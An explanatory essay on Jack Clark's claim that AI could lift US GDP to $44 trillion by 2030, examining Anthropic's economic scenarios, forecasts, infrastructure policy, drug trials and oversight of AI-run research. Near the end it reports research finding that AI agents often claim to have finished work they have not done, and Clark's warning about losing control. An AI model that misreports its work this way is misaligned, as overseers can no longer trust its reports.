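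Changing occupation is slow because employers prefer people with experience. In the model, when a cognitive worker looks for a job outside the cognitive occupations, the search is normally 17 percent as effective as the same effort by someone who already does that kind of work. The economists estimated this figure from past job changes. In the extreme scenario they lower it to 4 percent, reasoning that many people would be looking at once for jobs that do not exist yet. The 4 percent figure is an assumption, since AI has not yet displaced enough people to measure it.

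Wages also affect unemployment. If employers could immediately cut cognitive wages far enough, they would keep most of their staff. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages close half the gap in a year, but they note that economists have not agreed on a figure. Their results for other speeds differ widely:

| Part of the wage gap that closes in a year | Cognitive wages against the no-AI path | Unemployment, cognitive workers | GDP above the no-AI path |
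|---|---|---|---|
| All, immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% | 36.6% |
| Half (used for Clark's figure) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 32.4% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | 21.7% | 30.5% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% | 29.2% |

GDP changes fairly little, but cognitive workers face either a drastic pay cut or mass unemployment. The most quoted figures for these workers, an 11.5 percent loss in pay and a 17.9 percent unemployment rate, are therefore one of many possible combinations. The finding that cognitive workers lose a great deal is more reliable than either figure.

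The model probably understates what displaced workers lose. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns the average wage of the other occupations, with no penalty for being a beginner. Real displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before, and those who change occupation lose the most.

The economy could afford to compensate cognitive workers. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, or $4 trillion a year, would bring their total income back to its no-AI level and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent better off. The transfer would be roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. The economists stress that such transfers usually do not happen on their own, and that none on this scale has ever followed a change in technology. Many of the people who would have to find the money were in Clark's audience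 in Bangkok, and he told NPR in September that "policymakers should get ready to spend".

Compensation is harder to afford if AI spreads widely without making work much cheaper. Korinek and colleagues modeled a case that combined the substantial scenario's capabilities, adoption and productivity gains with scarce capital and the extreme scenario's disruption of work. GDP was 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, and protecting cognitive workers' income would have taken 84 percent of that gain.

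### Whether such growth requires new inventions

The calculation behind Clark's figure includes no new industries, although he infers that growth of this size would require new industries and inventions. His inference sounds reasonable because electricity and the car brought both. In the calculation, however, AI does the same cognitive tasks as before at a lower cost, and people spend the savings on more of the same goods and services. The closest thing to new work is the new tasks that AI creates for people, which the economists set to zero in the extreme scenario.

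The model includes new discoveries, but they have little time to raise GDP by 2030. Research spending rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030 with or without AI, so when AI makes the economy 32 percent larger, research spending is 32 percent larger too. According to the equation economists use for ideas, a permanent increase of that size would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10 percent larger, but this would take decades. By 2030 the stock is 0.6 percent larger, equivalent to about four months of ordinary progress. This adds roughly $0.25 trillion to GDP, out of a total gain of almost $11 trillion.

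The $44 trillion figure assumes that research spending rises by about a third, while Clark's billion virtual scientists would multiply the number of researchers by 100. If the virtual scientists sped up discovery as much as he hopes, their contribution would be in addition to the $44 trillion.

The economists describe the effects of innovation in their model as "likely a lower bound" because they left out important ways in which research and automation could reinforce each other. For example, a discovery in the model makes people more productive at everything they do, but it does not enable machines to do anything new. More than one of the outside economists who reviewed a draft thought that Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

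The calculation also depends on the invention of better AI. AI in 2026 cannot do half of all cognitive work, so somebody, or some AI system, has to develop AI that can. Anthropic thinks this would probably take recursively self-improving AI. Korinek and colleagues do not model that process, but they say its benefits are "hard-coded" into the productivity gains they assume. Anyone who raises the $44 trillion to allow for self-improving AI therefore risks counting the same progress twice.

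This is the best defense of Clark's inference. The extreme scenario depends mainly on invention in his own industry, and does not require AI to find new drugs, batteries or materials. An AI system that never made a scientific discovery but was very good at accounting, sales and legal work could produce most of the $44 trillion. If offices were slow to adopt AI, it could transform mathematics and biology by 2030 while GDP stayed close to the modest scenario.

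### What the model leaves out

Several omissions probably make the extreme scenario's GDP too high. Fortune pointed out that the economists calculate how much the economy could produce without checking whether anyone would buy it. With unemployment at nearly 12 percent and cognitive workers earning 31 percent less in total, many households would cut their spending. Businesses that lost customers would then lay off more people, including some whose jobs AI cannot do. Governments and central banks could counteract this by giving people money or lowering interest rates, but the model leaves out policy responses too.

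It also has no recessions or financial crises. An investment boom as large as the one in the extreme scenario would require lenders and shareholders to stay confident for years, and a crash could stop construction of the machines meant to do the work. Political opposition could also stop it. Axios mentions resistance to data centers and demands to pause AI development as obstacles that the scenarios do not capture. The scenarios also do not account for catastrophes caused by AI.

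Other omissions lower the estimate. The explorer includes no advanced robots, so AI never takes over physical work, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Machines that did a task before 2024 do not become more productive at it. The explorer also leaves out the boost to demand from building data centers, an omission that several reviewers wanted Anthropic to make clearer.

These gaps matter little in the modest scenario, because people have few reasons to panic, protest or stop spending when the economy barely changes. They matter most in the scenario Clark chose, which some reviewers thought was better read as a thought experiment. Others disputed the assumption that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, since cheaper services can attract enough new customers to keep everyone employed. In the model, when the price of a task falls, demand for it always rises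 by a smaller percentage, so the economy needs fewer cognitive workers when AI helps them do more.

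## How plausible growth of that size is

Anthropic's economists attached no probabilities to their scenarios, and neither did Clark in his IMF lecture. Other people's forecasts are the nearest substitute, and hardly any come close to growth of 15 percent a year. But many forecasters have underestimated AI, and the economic data so far fit both modest growth and the beginning of extreme growth.

### What experts forecast

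The most detailed forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

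Participants forecast US growth twice, first taking all possibilities into account and then assuming that AI progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, by the end of 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks at no greater cost, and robots can help in any home or factory. This requires more progress than Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which AI never does physical work. The table gives the median forecasts of average annual growth. It groups the AI companies' employees and the policy researchers together as "AI experts".

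| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even 2.5 percent is optimistic by official standards. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine government and private forecasts for the same years, including one by the IMF, and eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

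These figures are five-year averages, whereas the extreme scenario's 15 percent is for 2029 alone. From the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, GDP grows by an average of about 8 percent a year in the extreme scenario, 3.7 percent in the substantial one and 2.3 percent in the modest one. So the participants' overall forecast is slightly above Anthropic's modest scenario. Their forecast for rapid progress is at or just below the substantial scenario, and within the 3 to 5 percent range that Clark once predicted.

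The survey also allows a rough estimate of how likely economists thought something like the extreme scenario was. On average, they gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. If it happened, their combined forecasts implied a 10 percent chance that growth would average more than 6.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4 percent. Someone who now gives rapid progress a 50 percent chance, but accepts the economists' view of its effects, would get 5 percent.

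The economists' most common reason was that new technologies take decades to spread, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, an aging population and falling immigration. Some thought that rapid progress could itself hold back growth if it led to unrest or drove many people out of work.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little by 2030, but a weaker reason for the economists' forecast of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. By then, businesses would have had at least 14 years to adopt machines that outperform people at most tasks. These economists may expect other obstacles to last for decades, or they may not have fully worked through what such machines would mean. They may also expect a boom in the 2030s that ends by 2045, which the survey's two periods would not cover.

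Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mostly because they have different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. Differences over how much AI will improve explain little of the disagreement. The economists as a group gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 percent chance and still forecast ordinary growth.

### Forecasters' record on AI

The survey ended in February 2026, before AI's string of major mathematical results, and forecasters have tended to be too cautious about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. The result supports Todd's own 2025 argument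 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he also found his own forecasts too slow.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer in each of the panel's three groups was between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview could already complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

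The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. But assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the experts' median date for it was still 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The Institute defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

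This record is a good reason to raise the 14 percent chance of rapid progress, but a much weaker reason to raise the growth forecasts of 3.3 to 3.7 percent, which are already conditional on rapid progress. For growth to reach the extreme scenario, the experts would also have to be badly wrong about economics, and nobody has yet been able to check how accurate they are on that.

### What the public expects

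In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic surveyed 10,980 US adults about the inputs to their model, such as what AI will be able to do by 2030 and how often people will use it, rather than asking them to forecast GDP. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40 percent of the work it could do, and expected it to shorten a suitable task by about a third.

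Korinek and colleagues then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path in 2030 and growth of 5.3 percent over the preceding year. Answers from a quarter of respondents implied a gain of 3 percent or less, and answers from another quarter implied 19 percent or more. About 30 percent of those surveyed thought AI would save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

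The results match the substantial scenario partly because the economists used that scenario's values for everything they had not asked about, including how easily businesses can add capital. In the Chicago Fed study, members of the public who were asked directly about growth gave a median forecast of 2.4 percent, compared with an average of about 3.7 percent in the substantial scenario over the same five years. People who expect capable AI but ordinary growth may not have thought through how such AI would affect growth. They may also be allowing for recessions, politics and other things that the model leaves out.

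The Forecasting Research Institute also found in one of its surveys that about 80 percent of each group thought little about the world would look different by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The question was not about GDP, and the answer would fit the substantial scenario, in which the streets would look much the same and unemployment would be under 5 percent. It is hard to reconcile with the extreme scenario, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job.

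The day before Clark's lecture, Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which found that 91 percent of the company's staff, but only 39 percent of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

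Part of the gap comes from experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff and 26 percent of other US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. The staff have early access to the best models and write a lot of code, which AI does unusually well. They may be seeing what other offices will see in a few years. But they may be generalizing from one of the easiest kinds of work to automate, and a nurse or a sales manager may never save as much time as a programmer.

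### Fifteen percent a year in history

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year over the past century. Even during the boom after the Second World War, from 1951 to 1973, total US output grew by an average of 4.06 percent a year, far slower than in the extreme scenario.

The 15.4 percent growth that Korinek and colleagues call unprecedented is unprecedented only for peacetime. In official US statistics, real GDP grew by about 18 percent in 1941, 19 percent in 1942 and 17 percent in 1943. The government was buying huge quantities of weapons, and factories and the armed forces took in millions of people who had been unemployed or had not been looking for work. Output fell by more than a tenth in 1946, after the war orders stopped. The war years show that an industrial economy can grow that fast, but they are a poor model for the extreme scenario, in which millions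 of people lose their jobs and the growth has to come from machines.

The fastest sustained growth of any large economy was in China, which averaged about 10 percent a year for three decades from around 1980. At that rate an economy doubles every seven years. China was catching up, so it could adopt technology that other countries had already developed. A country already at the technological frontier can't rely on that. China also moved hundreds of millions of people from farms to more productive work in factories and cities.

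AI could make frontier growth somewhat more like catch-up growth. Once an AI model can review contracts well, every law office can use it without building a factory or retraining for years. The extreme scenario also needs only a brief period of very fast growth, not three decades of it. But someone must first develop AI that can do half of all cognitive work, and in the economic model, businesses also need over 50 percent more capital than they would otherwise have.

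### Why economists' estimates differ

Daron Acemoglu of MIT is one of the most skeptical well-known economists. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP). According to Karger and colleagues, he reasons that most tasks exposed to AI are of low value, AI cannot yet do them reliably, or both.

Acemoglu's estimate adds up to a gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. Anthropic's modest scenario has the same gain by 2030, with AI doing 4 percent of all work and making that work 35 percent more productive. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work and makes it 123 percent more productive. Acemoglu and Anthropic both add up savings on individual tasks, so the huge difference between his estimate and the extreme scenario comes mainly from what they assume about the number of tasks and the size of the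 savings. Acemoglu was estimating the effects of AI as people might realistically adopt it in the near term, so his figure is weaker evidence about systems that can work alone for a day or more.

Other estimates fall in between. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and economists at the OECD put it at 0.25 to 0.6. The table compares these with Anthropic's scenarios and with earlier technologies. The figures for steam, from Inference Magazine, may not measure productivity exactly as the others do.

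| Technology or estimate | Added productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Steam engine, over 20 years | 0.2 |
| Steam engine, over the next 20 years | 0.38 |
| Information technology, late 1990s | 0.65 |
| AI, Acemoglu | 0.07 |
| AI, OECD economists | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| AI, Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| AI, modest scenario | 0.1 |
| AI, substantial scenario | 0.8 |
| AI, extreme scenario | 3.5 |

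The scenario values are averages from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. In the substantial scenario, AI would add slightly more to productivity growth than the computer boom of the 1990s did, and several published estimates allow for that. In the extreme scenario, it would add more than five times as much as that boom.

The IMF, which hosted Clark, also gives a much lower figure than he does. In February 2026 its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told an AI summit in Delhi that AI could raise global growth by 0.8 percentage points, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). If US growth rose by the same amount for four years, GDP would end up about 3 percent larger than it otherwise would have been, between the modest and substantial scenarios.

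Georgieva compared AI's effect on work to a tsunami. She said AI would affect 40 percent of jobs worldwide and 60 percent in advanced economies, enhancing some and eliminating others. The 60 percent is close to the share of US jobs that Anthropic's economists class as cognitive. AI can therefore affect most jobs in a country and still add less than a percentage point to the country's growth, if it changes only a small part of each job or saves little time on that part.

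At the other extreme, some economists think growth could eventually exceed anything in Anthropic's scenarios. Their argument depends on a feedback loop in which AI's discoveries make the economy richer and the extra output pays for more AI research. Korinek studied this kind of acceleration in a 2026 paper with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor.

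That claim is much weaker than Clark's audience might suppose, because it leaves 70 years after 2030 for the explosion to happen. The loop also depends on laboratories, factories and power plants, which take years to build. In early 2025, Inference Magazine took these bottlenecks into account and estimated that AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably toward the lower end. Three extra points would bring US growth to about 5 percent, roughly what the substantial scenario reaches in 2029, and nine would bring it to about 11 percent, still well short of 15.

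### The economy so far

Up to early 2026, AI had no clear effect on overall US economic growth. GDP grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 1 percent. In March 2026, Karger and colleagues judged that any effect of AI was still hard to separate from ordinary economic ups and downs.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues described AI's effects on the labor market so far as fairly muted, although AI use had grown rapidly. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gimbel and others that found the balance between occupations more and less exposed to AI was broadly stable.

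Young workers may be feeling the effects first. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. At 15 top technology companies, people with up to a year of experience make up about 7 percent of new hires, down from 15 percent in 2023, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers that had little to do with whether their employers had adopted AI. Something else, such as weaker demand, may explain at least part of the decline.

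### What 2027 and 2028 could show

Both a modest path and the first year of an extreme path would produce weak effects in 2026. In Anthropic's model, AI does only 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026 in every scenario. Up to then, GDP in the three scenarios never differs by more than a few tenths of a percent, and statisticians often revise GDP by that much. The absence of a boom in 2026 is therefore not evidence against the extreme scenario, but nothing in the data favors that scenario either.

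The table shows roughly how much AI would add to productivity growth in each of the next two years, as the scenarios diverge. It uses the first-order formula from the scenarios paper and assumes that the gain per task in the extreme scenario rises steadily from its 2026 level.

| Year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 2028 | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |

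Productivity growth normally varies by about a percentage point from year to year, so figures for 2027 would probably not distinguish the modest scenario from the substantial one. A gain of 1.9 points, nearly three times the effect of the 1990s computer boom, would strongly suggest the extreme scenario, and a gain of 4.5 points in 2028 would be unmistakable.

Economists do not have to wait for the national accounts, because they can measure the inputs to the model directly:

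- **Use of AI.** By the start of 2028, AI would be doing 7.4 percent of all work in the extreme scenario and 2.2 percent in the modest one. Surveys that only count the firms using AI cannot show this, but asking workers how often they use it for each task could.
- **Time saved.** Field trials can show whether the gain per task is still around 35 to 57 percent or is on its way to 123 percent.
- **Automation.** About half of the conversations on Claude's website, and three quarters of the use through its developer interface, already look like automation. The extreme scenario assumes 90 percent across the economy.
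- **Time between jobs.** A job search normally takes about three months. The extreme scenario's assumptions imply that a displaced worker would need about a year to find a job in a new occupation.

If AI were replacing cognitive workers on a large scale, their wages should also fall behind those of builders, cooks and drivers. J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found in 2026 that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had lagged since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen. The wage finding counts slightly against the extreme scenario, although employers are slow to cut pay and may stop hiring first.

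Total GDP could be a misleading measure of AI's effect. A burst of data center construction could raise it before AI had made anyone more productive, and a financial crash could lower it while AI was spreading quickly. The most useful comparison is therefore between similar businesses outside the AI industry that use AI to different degrees.

Weak numbers in 2028 would nearly rule out $44 trillion by 2030, because AI would then have to take over more than a quarter of the economy's work in a single year. A similar boom could still happen in the 2030s, since the same steep rise in adoption could begin later.

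## What Clark asked governments to do

Clark asked the officials in Bangkok to build infrastructure, move discoveries into use faster, decide what AI may do without supervision, and slow AI development. His prepared text contains no costs, deadlines or draft rules. The interview he gave the IMF's magazine during the meetings fills some of these gaps but conflicts with the lecture on one important point.

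### Electricity, computers and laboratories

Clark said he had spent ten years urging governments to build electricity and data center capacity, and that few had listened. Now the United States, China and increasingly the Middle East have most of the data centers, and prices are rising. He expects the next shortage to be in laboratories, scientific instruments and robots, because AI is moving into physical work, and he wants governments to start building before that shortage begins.

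His list of regions understates how far ahead the United States is:

- **Location.** By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The Middle East and everyone else share the remaining 18 percent.
- **Size.** China has only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centers, as Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.
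- **Ownership.** Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.
- **Chips.** A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's computing capacity through 2025.

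Few governments could change this by spending money. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A country also doesn't have to host data centers to benefit from AI, since a hospital in Nairobi can use a model that runs in Virginia.

Hosting data centers can even be a bad deal. The Tony Blair Institute argues in *Powering AI in the Global South* that the benefits may go to the countries where AI companies earn their revenue, while the host supplies the electricity and water. Countries competing for data centers may also outbid each other with tax breaks. India has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. GZERO Media (2026) describes smaller countries in the Caribbean, Central America and Southeast Asia that hope to attract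 data centers as they once attracted offshore banks.

A cheaper approach is to remove delays. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, advises governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend scarce public money on a lucrative industry. Its paper *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its value. A government that can save an investor that much by processing applications faster has less need to offer a subsidy.

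That advice suits countries where investors are already waiting. Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, thinks sub-Saharan Africa needs more. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, published two days before Clark's lecture, she recommended targeted subsidies and guarantees to attract private money for AI infrastructure there. She also warned that governments already have high debts and will have to make hard choices.

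Electricity is the safest investment on Clark's list. A power plant lasts for decades and also serves homes and factories, so it would be useful even in Anthropic's modest scenario. AI chips go out of date within a few years. Laboratories fall in between, because scientists could use them with or without virtual colleagues. Demand for electricity is also fairly predictable. Georgieva cites the International Energy Agency's expectation that data centers will use 3 percent of the world's electricity by 2030, more than Japan uses today.

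If many governments took Clark's advice at once, they would bid against each other for the same equipment. He told Bhatt that data center construction had already raised the prices of personal computers and memory chips, and that building for science and robotics would add to inflation. He did not mention this in the lecture, where it might have interested the central bankers in his audience.

### Whether developing countries can leapfrog

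In the lecture, Clark said that developing countries that supply raw materials for AI and science could "leapfrog" richer ones. They could build facilities to test what AI scientists propose and grow a scientific community around those facilities. 财联社 also reported that he said more countries could join the AI revolution by helping build data centers.

But when Bhatt asked who would capture AI's gains, Clark said that if he were finance minister of a low-income country, he would not spend money on expensive power plants or data centers. He would spend a little on measuring how AI was changing the labor market and some on placing graduates in jobs. He would invest the rest in existing companies or in other ways of profiting from the supply chains for AI, science and robots, and he did not mention testing facilities.

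The advice in the interview is closer to what development economists recommend. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves little room for expensive industrial policy, but that governments can still help businesses adopt AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. Such tools already help with medical screening and weather forecasts for farmers. The World Bank also thinks that countries need to adapt imported tools to their own languages and institutions.

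Clark's example of leapfrogging was 5G. Mobile phones spread quickly in poor countries because they let people skip the greater expense of running a copper wire to every house, and because customers paid for the network a few dollars at a time. A testing laboratory does not let a country skip much. It needs steady power, imported chemicals, technicians, and engineers who can repair the instruments, and a single long blackout can destroy a freezer full of samples. The IMF's *Unlocking the Potential* (2026), a study of AI in sub-Saharan Africa, lists electricity, digital infrastructure, technical skills and regulatory capacity as priorities, and a laboratory depends on all four.

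AI could supply some of the missing skills. An AI system can plan an experiment or interpret the results for a few dollars, which helps most where experts are scarce. It helps less when a pump breaks, and even in a mostly automated laboratory, the best model completed fewer than half of its tasks.

A country that tests a discovery usually does not own it, either. In the early 2020s, researchers in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Mali and Tanzania tested the malaria vaccine R21 on about 4,800 children. The University of Oxford had designed the vaccine, and the Serum Institute of India manufactures it. The African countries got an effective vaccine against a disease that kills hundreds of thousands of children a year, and their research centers gained experience, but the intellectual property stayed abroad. If virtual scientists in California proposed the next vaccine, the same would happen unless the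 host countries negotiated for royalties, guaranteed supplies or low prices before the trials began.

Clark's idea is most plausible for research that is hard to do elsewhere. The R21 trials had to take place where children get malaria, and countries have a similar advantage in testing crops for their own soils or methods of processing their own minerals.

A laboratory is of limited use if nobody adopts its findings. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF staff note published in April, summarizes a workshop on how very capable AI would affect the world economy. Participants named energy, power grids and data centers as limits on growth, but thought adoption depended largely on other things, such as regulatory uncertainty, slow-moving organizations and public trust in the technology. They expected rich countries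 to gain the most because of their better infrastructure, skills and institutions. Georgieva puts the gap in digital infrastructure between advanced and low-income countries at three to one.

Barhoumi and colleagues also give a reason not to wait. As robots reduce labor costs, companies may move factories back to rich countries, which would close the route by which many poor countries have grown. These are opinions from a workshop, not forecasts. They are also not entirely independent of Clark's figures, since Anton Korinek, who co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios, helped organize the event.

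In Thailand, the host country, former finance minister Korn Chatikavanij left the lecture asking whether his country would be a player in AI or only a customer. According to Post Today's *AI กำหนดอนาคตมนุษย์ ใครลงทุนดาต้า เซ็นเตอร์ ก่อน ได้เปรียบ* (2026), he also asked where Thailand would find the money to support people left behind if taxes on wages shrank and AI profits went to foreign owners. New data centers would not necessarily solve this, especially if the government had given up tax revenue to attract them. In neighboring Malaysia, the state of Johor has attracted data centers faster than anywhere else in Southeast Asia, and some residents now oppose further expansion.

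Clark asked governments to treat companies in these supply chains as a source of leverage and not let foreigners buy them. That could keep more of the profit at home, but it could also deter the foreign investors a poor country needs to develop its mines or factories.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Clark asked policymakers to help discoveries move faster "into the clinic, the factory, and the field". He did not say which steps to shorten. Drug approval in the United States is a useful example because its stages are well defined.

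A company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. Phase 1 trials usually involve a few dozen people and phase 2 trials a few hundred. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. The company then applies for approval. Human trials commonly take six years or more in total, while the FDA's standard review of a new drug takes about one year. Even an instant review would remove only a small part of the delay.

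Governments can save more time by making trials easier to run. In March 2020 British researchers began the RECOVERY trial of treatments for Covid-19. They enrolled patients in ordinary hospitals, asked doctors to record very little, and tested several drugs against one comparison group. In about 100 days, without lowering the standard of evidence, they found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. But they had plenty of patients and could measure the result within 28 days, and Alzheimer's researchers have neither advantage.

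Another way to save time is to accept weaker evidence. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious conditions based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, if the company promises to confirm the benefit later. In 2011 it approved Makena this way to prevent premature births. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

An "avalanche" of new drugs would make weak evidence more dangerous. Suppose 90 percent of drugs that work pass a trial, and 2.5 percent of useless drugs also pass by chance. The table shows what share of the drugs that pass would be useless.

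| Share of tested drugs that really work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 percent | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1 percent | 73% | 7% |

One trial might be enough if AI produces much better drug candidates, but if it produces many more candidates of lower quality, one is far too few and the FDA would be right to insist on its traditional two. AI-discovered drugs have so far passed phase 2 at about the average rate, so the evidence does not yet justify a lower standard.

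The table covers only drugs that don't work. Some drugs also cause harm, and even a large trial can miss it. A trial of 3,000 people has about a three in four chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Thalidomide is the classic example of a harmful drug. In 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it without more evidence of safety. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children in countries that had approved it.

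Delay also kills people, but those deaths are harder to see because nobody can name the patients an unapproved drug would have saved. The safest way to meet Clark's request is to pay for more trial sites, share comparison groups between trials, and monitor patients closely after approval. Most of these measures cost money, but none requires regulators to assume a drug works before someone has shown that it does.

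### Research that AI may do alone

Clark said AI should not do every kind of science without supervision just because it can. In biology, where the danger is a designed pathogen, he wants "the strictest human oversight and transparency".

Applying this to all of biology would be expensive and mostly pointless. If a person had needed to approve each of the 36,000 protein recipes GPT-5 tested, the robotic laboratory would have lost most of its benefit. It makes more sense for people to set limits in advance, such as which organisms and genes the system may use, and to have the laboratory stop when an experiment would cross one. They could then supervise research on human viruses far more closely than research on making enzymes cheaper.

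Strict rules for registered laboratories would not stop someone who runs a freely available model on a private computer. But to make a virus from a design, that person would normally have to order DNA from a company or own a machine that makes it, so checks on DNA orders would catch some people whom rules about AI would miss. Transparency also needs limits. Inspectors should see the details of a dangerous experiment, but publishing them could help a future attacker.

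Clark was less definite about AI research. He said that laboratories "like Anthropic" would have to decide how closely to supervise research done by AI, that mistakes could mean losing control of the technology, and that rules would probably be necessary. Leaving the decision to the companies is the weak part of his position, because supervision takes time and a company that supervises carefully may fall behind one that does not. Outsiders also have little to observe, since the research happens on the company's computers and produces no product until the end.

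AI agents already need supervision. Lee and colleagues found that agents often claim in research papers to have finished work they have not done. Such a claim wastes readers' time in a plasma physics paper, but in a study of whether a new model is safe to release, it could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

#### The student in Tokyo

The physics student in Tokyo told Clark that AI can do many experiments. Clark said he did not know which ones students should still do and which they should leave to AI.

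This question is harder than the one about viruses because we can't answer it by considering danger alone. Few experiments in a university physics department could hurt anyone outside the room. If the only aim is to get the result, the student should let AI do every experiment it can do better or more cheaply.

But a student's experiment is also meant to train a physicist. A supervisor who had once trusted a misleading instrument reading might have caught Claude Opus 5.5's confident error about the heated plate. Someone who had only read AI reports would have had less reason to suspect a mistake. Clark's plan needs millions of people with hands-on experience to direct the virtual scientists.

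No single laboratory has much reason to provide the training. A laboratory saves money by giving beginners' work to AI and hiring people who trained elsewhere, but if every laboratory does this, beginners will have nowhere to learn. Korn raised a similar problem after the lecture, saying that new graduates were already struggling because AI does entry-level tasks better and faster, according to Post Today.

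A partial answer comes from aviation, where autopilots do most of the flying on long flights but pilots still practice flying by hand so that they can take over. Physics departments could likewise require students to do each common type of experiment themselves before delegating it, and to check AI on some experiments whose results they already know. The department would have to set this rule, because a student who adopted it alone would publish less than classmates who delegated everything.

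### How much people need to understand

Clark also asked how much of the science done by AI people should insist on understanding. He expects that within a few years AI systems will invent scientific equipment suited to their own way of working rather than to the human mind, and he asked whether people should have to understand that equipment before they use it.

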